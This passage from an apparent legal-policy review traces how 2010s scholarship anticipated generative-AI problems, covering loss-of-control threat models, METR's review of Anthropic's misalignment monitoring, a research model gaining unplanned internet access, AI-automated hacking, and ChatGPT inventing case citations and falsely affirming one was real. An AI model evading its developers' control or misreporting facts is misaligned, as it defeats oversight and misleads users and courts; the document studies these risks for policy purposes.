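Wang and Barocas give three other reasons for treating generative AI differently from predictive AI. The uses of a predictive system raise a shared set of concerns about fairness and transparency, while a model that writes children's stories, contracts and code raises concerns that are unrelated to one another. Generative AI also raises issues of copyright, defamation and weapons, each with its own law and experts. Finally, a chain of companies stands between the developer and the harm, which makes it hard to say who was responsible for what.

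Wang and Barocas recommend that regulators focus on uses and consequences instead of technical features. They cite the EU's rules on genetically modified crops as a warning. Those rules targeted one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. Thresholds such as 10^25 operations encourage the same evasion. Wang and Barocas would accept such thresholds only where use-based rules are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. They mainly have catastrophic risks in mind.

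This puts them closer to the 2021 proposal than to the final Act, since the Commission also began with uses. But the Commission classified a system by the purpose its supplier declared, which misses a general-purpose chatbot. A rule that binds whoever does the hiring, by contrast, applies to a recruiter whatever program she uses. It would not cover Holmen's case, though, or that of a teenager confiding in a companion chatbot, because nobody in those cases is making a decision about hiring or lending.

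The argument for separate rules for predictive and generative models is strongest for methods such as audits and weakest for statutes. An LLM that ranks CVs is a generative model used for prediction. If each type of model had its own law, the LLM's user would end up arguing over which one applied, even though the applicant's complaint would be the same under either.

### The four tests

Scholars of automated decisions identified the problems in their own field as well as anyone in the 2010s. Amazon's recruiting tool, Michigan's fraud accusations and Mobley's rejections all fit patterns they had described. They did not describe a system with no set purpose, although Zittrain had put forward the idea in 2008.

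The earlier scholarship's framings held up in part. Disparate impact applies unchanged when an LLM ranks people, automation bias may matter more than before, and generativity remains a useful concept. Due process and the right to explanation offer little to someone whom a chatbot defames or harms, because there is no decision to contest. Intended purpose, the central framing of the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, failed for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add a chapter to cover them.

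Of the remedies, the right to an explanation has the best claim to have worked. The Court of Justice has confirmed it for credit scores, but no court has applied it to an LLM's decision. The AI Act's logging duties resemble the audit trails Citron proposed, but they will remain untested until the high-risk rules apply. Judging by its first months, New York's audit law failed, since most employers published no audit results.

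In the United States, Barocas and Selbst testified to the employment regulator, and Venkatasubramanian went to work in the White House. These scholars' influence is harder to prove in Europe because the Court of Justice does not cite scholars in its judgments, but its reading of "meaningful information" is close to the one Selbst and Powles published in 2017.

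## Catastrophic risk and proposals for an AI regulator

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk address dangers that most legal scholars of the 2010s left to philosophers and computer scientists. One is loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop it from acting against their wishes. The other is misuse, in which people use AI to kill or injure on a large scale or to cripple essential services. None of the fourteen We Robot papers that describe a chatbot's problems deals with either danger. The few lawyers who did write about them disagreed about how much attention lawmakers should give them.

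### Two lawyers on loss of control

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern, thought it quite plausible that machines would match human intelligence. He expected computer hardware to reach the brain's capacity between 2025 and 2030 if progress kept its pace. He thought machines would then soon overtake people because they could help improve themselves.

He still called the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown. He argued that people assume a clever machine would want power because humans do, but humans got that drive from evolution and a machine need not have it. He was more concerned about indifference, where a machine solves a problem in a way that hurts people because nobody programmed it to consider their welfare. He thought programmers could fix indifference much more easily than malice.

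McGinnis was partly answering Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had urged humanity to give up research that might lead to such machines. McGinnis argued that governments would not abandon a technology their armies needed and that inspectors could not verify a treaty, since "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." He wanted the US government to fund "friendly AI" instead, AI that would not decide to harm humans. Officials could not write specifications for something nobody knew how to build, so panels of scientists would choose among research proposals, as they do for medical grants. He returned to the idea in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, where he also proposed green cards for computer science students.

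Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in private practice, was more worried. His *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) distinguished a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer direct it, from a loss of general control, when nobody can. A hacker who steals a trading program causes a loss of local control. Scherer considered a loss of general control far more dangerous, unless the system's goals happen to match the public's. He borrowed an example from a standard AI textbook, in which a machine told to minimise human suffering ends the human race because people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Such a machine might understand exactly what its designers meant and still not act on it.

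Scherer argued that even readers who doubt AI could cause human extinction should see a problem, because control would get harder as systems became faster and more independent. He listed four features of AI research that make it hard to regulate. It needs little visible infrastructure, its contributors may be scattered across the world, they may build components without knowing what others will use them for, and outsiders may be unable to see how the result works. But he noted that Google and its rivals were already spending heavily on AI, and he expected large, visible companies to lead, especially if computing power turned out to be crucial.

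That expectation was right. People working in garages did not build the most powerful models, though they can alter one once a company has published its weights. Both authors were less accurate about how a machine gets its goals. They described programmers writing an objective into the system, which let McGinnis treat indifference as a gap in the instructions. Nobody writes an LLM's goals that way. Training shapes its behaviour, and engineers then have to test the result.

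### Calo's case against the subject

Calo's 2017 guide to AI policy for lawmakers discussed the "AI apocalypse" last, as a possible distraction. He relied on AI researchers who saw no path from existing methods to a machine with even a lower mammal's general intelligence, and no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. He found the usual accident scenario unlikely because it requires a machine simple enough to pursue one arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, yet clever enough to outwit humanity. He took malicious people more seriously, but thought their crimes were unlikely to end humanity.

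He mainly argued that attention to catastrophic risk would take lawmakers' limited time away from the harm software was already doing to people in courts, workplaces and welfare offices. He accepted that even a remote chance of disaster deserved some thought, and mentioned that he had met established computer scientists who were worried.

Brian Haney, a lawyer who runs a company, objected that scholars like Calo ignored how fast AI was advancing and so gave regulators bad advice. Haney was right about capabilities. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that, of the research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

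His doubt about the paperclip machine has held up better, since LLMs are good at working out what people mean. But as Scherer pointed out, a system can understand its instructions and still disregard them, so that ability is only partly reassuring. The argument about opportunity cost does not depend on predicting what AI will be able to do. The EU has postponed its rules on hiring and credit software, but nothing shows that worry about catastrophe was the reason.

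### What the Malicious Use report forecast

In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and terrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the results. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the paper against legal personhood for robots. It covered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. It left out accidents, as well as races in which companies neglect safety to get ahead.

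Brundage and colleagues reasoned that AI would make attacks less expensive to carry out. A criminal who wants to deceive people by email can send the same crude message to millions, or research one victim and write her a convincing message, a technique called spear phishing. Spear phishing works better but takes skilled labour. If software does the research and writing, the criminal can send tailored messages to many people, and may not need to speak their language. Across many kinds of attack, Brundage and colleagues expected existing threats to grow, new ones to appear, and typical attacks to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

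| Forecast in 2018 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Software writes personal messages for fraud | Fred Heiding and colleagues reported in 2024 that 54 per cent of people clicked links in AI-written emails, the same as for human experts' emails |
| Imitated voices deceive victims | In 2019 thieves reportedly used an imitation of an executive's voice to take about $243,000 from a British energy company |
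| AI helps to find flaws in software | Recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026, and the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the rise |
| AI automates much of a hacking campaign | Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state group had used Claude this way against about thirty targets |
| Terrorists turn commercial robots into weapons | Armed drones are common in war, but the report's assassin disguised as a cleaning robot remains fiction |

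The digital forecasts were good, though several came true after the five-year period ended. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled. AI also helps defenders find flaws first, as Brundage and colleagues had hoped.

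"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) came closer to describing an LLM than most law professors of the time did, predicting that "convincing chatbots" might win people's trust through long conversations. But its examples of physical attacks involved drones, vehicles and robots, whereas most lists of dangers now begin with a chatbot helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

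They mostly recommended cooperation and research. They suggested that experts attack AI systems to find weaknesses ("red teaming"), that researchers consider the risks before publishing, and that developers might let customers use a powerful model without handing over its technical details. Leading American developers now do all three to some extent. OpenAI, which employed three of the report's authors in 2018, held back the full GPT-2 a year later. The report also raised the question of whether legislators should adjust the definition of hacking to cover tricking a machine, which Calo's team brought to We Robot two months later.

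### A commission that advises

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo 2014) began with drivers' complaints that their Toyotas accelerated without warning. The federal road safety agency could not tell whether the software was at fault, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought the government could not keep relying on NASA for this kind of help. Nevada had meanwhile defined "autonomous vehicles" so broadly that its law covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and the state had to rewrite it.

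He proposed a small federal body of engineers and lawyers with no power to make or enforce rules, at least at first. It would

- fund basic research in robotics
- attract technical experts who would otherwise avoid government work
- advise federal agencies on matters such as driverless cars, trading programs and surgical robots
- advise federal, state and local lawmakers
- bring companies, officials, academics and campaigners together
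- submit briefs to courts in cases about complex software and hardware.

Calo replied to opponents of another agency that the United States had often created one for a new technology, such as radio or aviation. He conceded that existing bodies, including the standards agency NIST, could hold the expertise, but he expected spreading it among them to work less and less well. He also hoped that the commission would be the "kernel" of an agency that might one day regulate. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that his good intentions about an advisory role would last, given the history of other agencies.

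The government later did roughly what he had considered second best. In 2023 the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It dealt with AI models rather than robots, tested companies' models by voluntary agreement, and could not stop a release.

### An agency that certifies

Scherer wanted an agency with more influence, but without the power to ban products. Under his Artificial Intelligence Development Act, Congress would set the goal of making AI safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. Experts at the agency would define AI, subject to Congress's approval, and publish certification standards, while courts would decide lawsuits.

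A company would first test its system in a closed environment, exempt from strict liability. The rules might forbid testing on networked computers, on machines that can move objects, or above some threshold of computing power. The company would then hand over the source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. It could certify a system for some settings only, and approve new versions through a faster process.

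The certificate would change what an injured person has to prove. Suppose one company develops a medical assistant, another sells it to hospitals, and its advice injures a patient who loses $2 million. If the system is certified, she has to prove that someone was negligent, and a public fund may pay if the negligent company is bankrupt. If it is uncertified, the companies are strictly liable, so she does not have to prove negligence. She can collect the full $2 million from either company, and the two then divide the cost between themselves. If the seller altered a certified system, a judge decides at what point it departed from the approved version, and strict liability applies from then on.

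This gives companies a reason to seek approval without requiring it, and gives sellers a reason to check what they sell. It has two weaknesses for LLMs. The first is that certifying a system for one setting makes sense for a car, but a general-purpose model is used in many settings, and developers update their models often. The second is that the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a system has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only $50 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. The threat has no effect at all for a disaster that would leave nobody to sue.

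Scherer wrote that if AI really posed a catastrophic risk, the government might need something like the drug approval process, in which nobody may sell a product without permission. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a similar system to the Senate in May 2023. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes his call for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", which the president of Microsoft soon echoed. Congress has not created such an agency.

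### State laws and California's auditors

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) confirms that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI framework by September 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful, or "frontier", models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, if any are created.

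California's Senate Bill 53 came first, in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The largest must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include help with weapons and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Scherer had distinguished the kinds of lost control nine years earlier.

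His remedy was not adopted. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. In 2024, Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to pay for yearly outside audits.

Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes a newer law, Senate Bill 813, that comes closer to certification. The state will approve private auditors, and developers may hire one. If a developer is sued, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, had proposed a partly similar system, but theirs would have required companies to buy supervision from private regulators.

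Companies have much less reason to use California's auditors than they would have had to seek Scherer's certificate, because an unaudited company does not face strict liability. The judge in *Walters* refused to hold OpenAI strictly liable for a defamatory falsehood. Outside product liability, American developers generally face the negligence rule that Scherer would have reserved for certified systems.

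In November 2026 Newsom proposed AI rules that went beyond the bill he had vetoed. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) lists emergency power for the state to shut AI down, baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. According to Moses, a Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out Senate Bill 53 will affect other governments too.

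### Company promises and outside checks

Companies had begun writing safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in 2023. Companies have also paused or delayed training. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, much as Scherer's testing rules would have required. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

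The best evidence of how reliable such promises are is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developer's wishes was low. The best guess of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was that this was right, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing material omitted from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

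This kind of review does much of what Scherer wanted the staff of his proposed agency to do, but the reviewer cannot deny certification. Anthropic let METR see material it withheld from the public, but a company with more to hide could refuse.

Federal policy also relies on voluntary agreement. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards are settled.

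| Proposal | Who checks | Pressure on a company that refuses | Nearest equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for friendly AI (2010) | Scientific reviewers | None | Small public grants for safety research |
| Robotics commission (2014) | Government experts, as advisers | None | The AI centre at NIST |
| Certification agency (2016) | A federal agency | Strict liability | California's voluntary audits, without the strict liability |
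| Licensing agency (2023) | A federal agency | It may not build or keep the system | None |
| Regulatory markets (2023) | Private regulators | It breaks the law | California's approved auditors, but voluntary |

### Whether catastrophe should have been central

People who think so can point to the gap between METR's findings and the rules now in force. If the models are safe mostly because they are weak, and they are getting stronger every few months, then lawmakers already needed an inspectorate with trained staff. Calo argued in 2014 that government should build up expertise early, but three years later he discouraged the fear that might have persuaded Congress to pay for it.

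In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they expect people and organisations to determine how fast the effects arrive, and they see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They therefore give priority to reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

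The disagreement depends largely on whether there would be warning before a disaster. Fraud and hacking grow over months, which gives banks and software companies time to adapt, so resilience is a good answer to most of what Brundage and colleagues forecast. It is a weaker answer to a model that evades its developer's control, if the first serious case could be too destructive to recover from. METR's review showed that outsiders could not confidently rule out such a case from the company's evidence, though it did not show that one is near. The two camps agree on more than their arguments suggest. Bommasani was a lead writer of the 2025 expert report that informed Senate Bill 53, and outside inspection would help under either view.

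### The four tests

A few lawyers identified the dangers of loss of control and malicious use in the 2010s, but most of the field neglected them. Scherer described loss of control clearly enough that his account fits the California statute. The *Malicious Use* report's specific forecasts about crime and hacking mostly came true, but the report was written mainly by technical and policy researchers, so legal scholars deserve little of the credit.

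These framings were partly right. Scherer was right about large companies and about machines that understand an instruction without following it. McGinnis was right to worry more about indifference than malice, but he made the solution sound too easy. Calo's claim that catastrophic risk was a distraction failed to the extent that it depended on his view of the technology, but his warning against neglecting present harms is still reasonable.

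Almost all of the proposed remedies are untested. No government has tried certification backed by strict liability, and California will not publish its criteria for auditors until 2027. Public grants for safety research exist but are tiny compared with what companies spend, as Scherer predicted. Calo's advisory commission came closest to being put into practice, as a testing centre that could advise but not compel.

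Lawmakers did not visibly draw on McGinnis or Scherer. If the two scholars' ideas reached statutes at all, they did so through AI researchers and company executives who had been worrying about the same things. California did consult a legal scholar, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. He helped lead the 2025 expert group and co-wrote the Carnegie report on putting the law into practice.

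## Why some framings lasted and others failed

In all eight cases, scholars of the 2010s named the problem at least in part, and each set of framings partly fitted LLMs.

| Case | Problem named | Framing fitted | Remedy worked | Courts or lawmakers used the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Held | Held in part | Untested | Held in part |
| Liability | Held in part | Held in part | Untested | Held in part |
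| Copyright | Held in part | Held in part | Held in part | Held in part |
| Companionship | Held | Held in part | Untested | Held in part |
| Software agents | Held | Held in part | Untested | Held in part |
| Forgery and attack | Held | Held in part | Untested | Held in part |
| Automated decisions | Held in part | Held in part | Held in part | Held in part |
| Catastrophic risk | Held in part | Held in part | Untested | Failed |

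The column on framings looks uniform because every case had several rival framings, some of which lasted. The remedies did worst, largely because hardly anyone tried them. In six cases, no legislature or court has used the main proposals for long enough to judge them. The two exceptions are the American refusal to grant copyright to authorless works, which has done no visible harm so far, and the European right to an explanation of a credit score. In the last column, "failed" means that lawmakers made no visible use of the work.

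### Working backwards from a later list

A history that starts from what scholars wrote can't reveal problems that none of them thought of, so it helps to start from the questions generative AI later raised as well. In *Unsettled Law*, Atkinson and Morrison (2024) collected unsettled legal questions about generative AI under seven fields of law. There are 26, counting each heading and any question that opens a field. A question has an ancestor if a scholar or a court had raised it about software before 2021.

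Several precursors come from privacy and Internet law, not from writing on robots. Atkinson and Morrison ask what becomes of Europeans' right to have their personal data erased when nobody can find the data inside a trained model. Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards had addressed a version of this question in *Algorithms That Remember* (2018), arguing that some trained models may themselves count as personal data because an attacker can recover people's information from them. Atkinson and Morrison also ask whether a program trespasses when it ignores a website's instructions to stay out. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California had already used a trespass theory against a company whose software copied auction listings.

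| Field | Questions | Clear ancestor | An example | Weak or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 6 | 4 | Grimmelmann on machines that may copy what people may not | Pirated sources (weak); how often a model must infringe (missing) |
| Privacy | 4 | 4 | Veale and colleagues on models as personal data | |
| Torts | 6 | 5 | Calo on the mushroom encyclopedia | Data passed through a nonprofit (missing) |
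| Contracts | 2 | 2 | Early Internet cases on whether a site's terms bind a visiting program | |
| Crime | 2 | 2 | Calo on harm that nobody intended | |
| Property | 4 | 4 | *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* | |
| Free speech and Section 230 | 2 | 1 | Wu on machine speech | Section 230 and text the service writes itself (weak) |
| All seven | 26 | 22 | | 2 weak, 2 missing |

That means 85 per cent have a clear precursor. Atkinson and Morrison themselves missed one. They wrote that generative AI may have prompted the first "serious debate" about whether the First Amendment covers a non-human's output, but a footnote in Balkin's 2015 essay lists four pieces from 2012 and 2013 on search engines and speech.

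The high share makes sense if Cooper and colleagues are right that generative AI "inherits essentially all of the issues" of earlier machine learning, because people can use it for the same tasks. They added that someone could use it to commit any crime or tort that involves communication. One of their examples is a mushroom foraging guide, found on sale in August 2023, that was produced with an LLM's help and gave wrong information about which species are poisonous. Calo had used nearly the same example eight years earlier, but with a guide written by people.

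The two questions that earlier scholarship did not raise are about scale. One is whether the law should treat a model that reproduces a protected passage once in a million prompts like a model that does it once in ten. The other is whether a company may train on files that a nonprofit copied lawfully and then released to everyone, perhaps with funding from the company. Neither question was pressing until companies trained models on a large part of the web. There was at least a hint of the problem of pirated sources, since the EU's 2019 copyright directive allowed text mining only of works to which the miner had lawful access.

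The count is generous. Almost any machine raises the question "Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm?", and a stricter reader would count fewer precursors. Atkinson and Morrison also have no entry on software that shops for its owner or on people who grow attached to chatbots, although scholars had written about both by 2015.

### Citations to cases that do not exist

The list also leaves out the best-known legal mishap involving an LLM. In 2023 Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes.

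Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, has kept a public database of AI hallucinations in legal filings since April 2025. It held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November 2026 for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About 60 per cent date from 2026, but the number fell over the first three quarters of that year, from 462 to 435 to 376. The first 54 days of the fourth quarter had 117 cases, a rate that would bring the quarter's total to about 200, although some cases will surely turn up late. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and doubts that invented citations are a major problem. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reports that the British tally of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October.

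These figures cover only what judges noticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which this was only alleged. A fall in the count could therefore mean fewer errors, or errors that are harder to spot. Hicks describes mistakes that "range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client", and a judge is much less likely to write a ruling about a bad argument than about a case that does not exist.

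Writers in the 2010s discussed automated legal work at length, mostly as a question about jobs. *The Great Disruption* (McGinnis and Pearce, 2014) predicted that machine intelligence would erode lawyers' monopoly and make legal services cheaper and more transparent. *Lola v Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession* (Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018) centres on the case of a contract lawyer who earned $25 an hour for sorting documents and sought overtime pay. In that case, an appeals court reasoned in 2015 that someone whose tasks "could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practising law, which implies that the practice of law shrinks whenever software improves.

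Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, were more sceptical. They thought a computer could take over a task only if someone could reduce it to instructions or to a statistical pattern in past examples. Baseball reports passed this test because software can rebuild a game from the record of every pitch and fill in stock phrases. Briefs failed it because the facts of a case determine which law applies, the law determines which facts matter, and lawyers on opposite sides may cite the same precedent. They called the use of precedent "currently impossible" to model and expected automation to have little effect on jobs in legal writing.

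Rob Carty, a practising lawyer, came closest to anticipating the problem of invented precedents. Carty (2019), in *Computer-Written Legal Briefs Are Closer Than You Think*, predicted that machines would soon draft briefs for lawyers to polish. He had just read about OpenAI's new system, which wrote convincing news stories that were entirely made up. He also warned that computers are "perfectly capable of making grievous mistakes" and that licensed lawyers would have to supervise them. But he did not consider that a machine drafting a brief might invent a precedent.

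The legal software of the time helps to explain the omission. Remus and Levy describe a research tool from ROSS Intelligence that ranked passages from a database of legal documents by how likely each was to be the best answer. Such a tool can return the wrong case but not an invented one, so lawyers used to searching databases had no reason to check whether a case existed. An LLM without a search tool generates citations one probable token at a time, as it does all its text, so it can cite a case that doesn't exist.

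Unless a warning appeared in some bar journal, the scholarship missed the specific problem of fabricated citations. The general problem of relying too much on automated systems was already known. Citron had described automation bias in 2008, and courts already required lawyers to check what they filed, so Castel needed no new rule. Carty relied on the licensing of lawyers as a safeguard, but Hicks reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose.

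Publicity did not solve the problem either. Willison (2025) recalled expecting in 2023 that the *Mata* story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, and called that assumption naive.

### Hardware, relationships and choices

Some framings may have lasted because they were about relationships between people rather than hardware. This explanation fits the dispute between Calo and Balkin well, since Calo's focus on embodiment failed and Balkin's substitution effect lasted. It also fits apparent authority, which depends on what a shop could reasonably believe, and disparate impact, which compares groups of applicants.

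Whether a framing described a relationship or a technology does not fully explain whether it lasted. "Tricking a robot" describes a mechanism and generativity describes a quality of a technology, yet both lasted. "Intended purpose" describes a relationship between a supplier and its customers, and it failed before the EU had finished writing the AI Act. The assumptions behind each failed framing are a better explanation.

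| Framing that failed or came under strain | What it took for granted | What happens with an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine as newspaper, chosen message, speech product | A person selected the content | Nobody selected the sentence |
| Wu's concierge | An opinion comes from the programmer or the user | It comes from the writing of many strangers |
| Grimmelmann's traceable contribution | Some person supplied the expression | The user supplied an idea |
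| Intended purpose | The supplier chose the use | The user chooses it later |
| Due process and explanation | Somebody made a decision about a person | The chatbot defames someone without deciding anything |
| Embodiment | The dangerous machine moves | It writes |

Five of the six framings that failed assumed that somebody had made a choice about a sentence, a use or an applicant, and that a court could examine that choice. The sixth, embodiment, failed because of hardware. The framings that lasted don't depend on such a choice. A listener can benefit from a sentence that nobody chose, and a ranking can exclude Black applicants without anyone intending it.

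Calo's concept of emergence was the right one, but he applied it mainly to fault and crime. Much of the other scholarship kept looking for a person who had chosen the system's behavior.

A pattern in a dozen framings is easy to find after the fact, and this one doesn't account for the theory of nonexpressive use, which failed in *Ross* because the copier competed with the company it copied. The explanation still leads to a prediction about Perplexity's case, where the Ninth Circuit decided that the user, not the developer, accesses Amazon. That decision assumes that the user chose to go there, so it should become harder to defend as assistants decide for themselves which shops to visit.

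### Doctrine, timing and remedies

Existing law also influenced which questions scholars asked. Balkin observed that lawyers "tend to view technology through the lens of existing legal doctrines". In *Beyond Instrumentalism* (2018), Pasquale and Cockfield complained that research on law and technology sat in "conceptually sealed boxes" such as copyright or the liability of websites. Google and Facebook had won a string of cases on copyright, trademarks and competition. Each ruling may have been correct, but Pasquale and Cockfield argued that together the rulings helped give a few companies enormous power, which no single box covered.

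Legal doctrine helps explain some of the successes and some of the misses. A copyright lawyer faced with a machine that writes will ask who the author is, as Samuelson did in 1986, and most of the 26 questions are of this kind. Scholars writing about training usually start from the Google Books case, in which libraries had lent Google the books. Nobody in that case had to ask whether the copies were stolen, so scholars had little reason to ask either, and piracy later cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. No single field covers attachment to chatbots, which involves injury law, free speech and consumer protection, or invented citations, which involve legal ethics and the study of AI.

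Fiction may also have influenced the questions scholars asked. Balkin pointed out that people had for millennia told stories about artefacts that come alive, from Pygmalion's statue to the Golem of Prague and *Terminator*. Nearly all the characters he listed have bodies. He warned lawyers not to confuse "the vividness of our imagination" with certainty about the future.

Writing closer to the arrival of LLMs helped scholars less than one might expect. At the We Robot conference, problems that arise with text alone were the subject of 7 of the 39 papers at the first three meetings counted and 7 of the 44 at the last three. Carty knew about OpenAI's text generator but did not foresee that such systems would invent legal cases. The European Commission based its AI Act proposal on intended purpose a year and a half before ChatGPT, although Zittrain had explained in 2008 why that would not work.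 Evidence helped Chesney and Citron, who wrote when people were already making sexual deepfakes.

Understanding the technology also helped, but that understanding did not come automatically with its release. Cooper and colleagues met in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. Some of the legal scholars there thought "pre-training" meant preparing the data before training, when it is the main stage of training itself. Anyone who makes that mistake will misjudge when a developer copies a book.

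Scholars were better at naming problems than at solving them, but the table makes the gap look larger than it is. Naming a problem only requires the scholar to be right, while a remedy also needs a legislature to adopt it, companies to comply and courts to uphold it. A remedy marked "untested" therefore often reflects inaction by Congress more than a weakness in the scholar's proposal. When lawmakers did act, they sometimes chose an idea that scholars had criticised, as they did with disclosure for companion chatbots.

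### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited an early royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem. Because Collingridge did not expect forecasting to improve much, he advised choosing policies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong.

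LLMs fit only half of this dilemma, because scholars foresaw more than the royal commission did. They had described machines that defame, console, forge and sell years before most people had used one. It was harder to foresee that one product would do all of these things.

Some AI products are easier to control than others. California could require suicide protocols for hosted chatbots within about three years of ChatGPT's release, so these are still fairly easy to change, but downloaded models are not. The courts could make Anthropic pay for copying millions of pirated books, but they could not undo the copying.

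Collingridge's dilemma also leaves out a stage that recurs in the eight cases, when people knew enough to act and could still have done so easily, but did not. Chesney and Citron posted their article on deepfakes in July 2018, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act nearly seven years later. In 2015, Hartzog described a machine that exploits affection, and the first state laws on AI companions came ten years later.

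Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the law's lag behind technology the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), he argued that it arises because lawmakers write rules as if technology will stand still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. His remedies include laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and industry codes that experts can revise quickly.

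The AI Act complicates the idea that legislation lags behind technology. Its chapter on general-purpose models, written hurriedly after a shock, already applies, while its rules on hiring and credit, which had been studied for years, do not. Slow legislation also does not always leave a gap, because courts and tribunals can apply existing law. A Georgia court decided *Walters* and a Canadian tribunal decided *Moffatt* without any new statute.

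### Is technology the right target?

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that "technology" is a useful thing to regulate. In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), she argued that the usual reasons for regulating, such as preventing injury or fraud, apply whether or not a technology is involved. In her view, technological change is special because it makes new activities possible, which lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules.

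In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she had sorted the resulting problems into four types, and LLMs have produced at least three of them:

- Some conduct may need a new rule, as with an app that generates naked pictures of classmates.
- Judges may be unsure how an old rule applies, as with free speech and chatbot output.
- An old rule may cover too much or too little, as the hacking statute may do with prompt injection.
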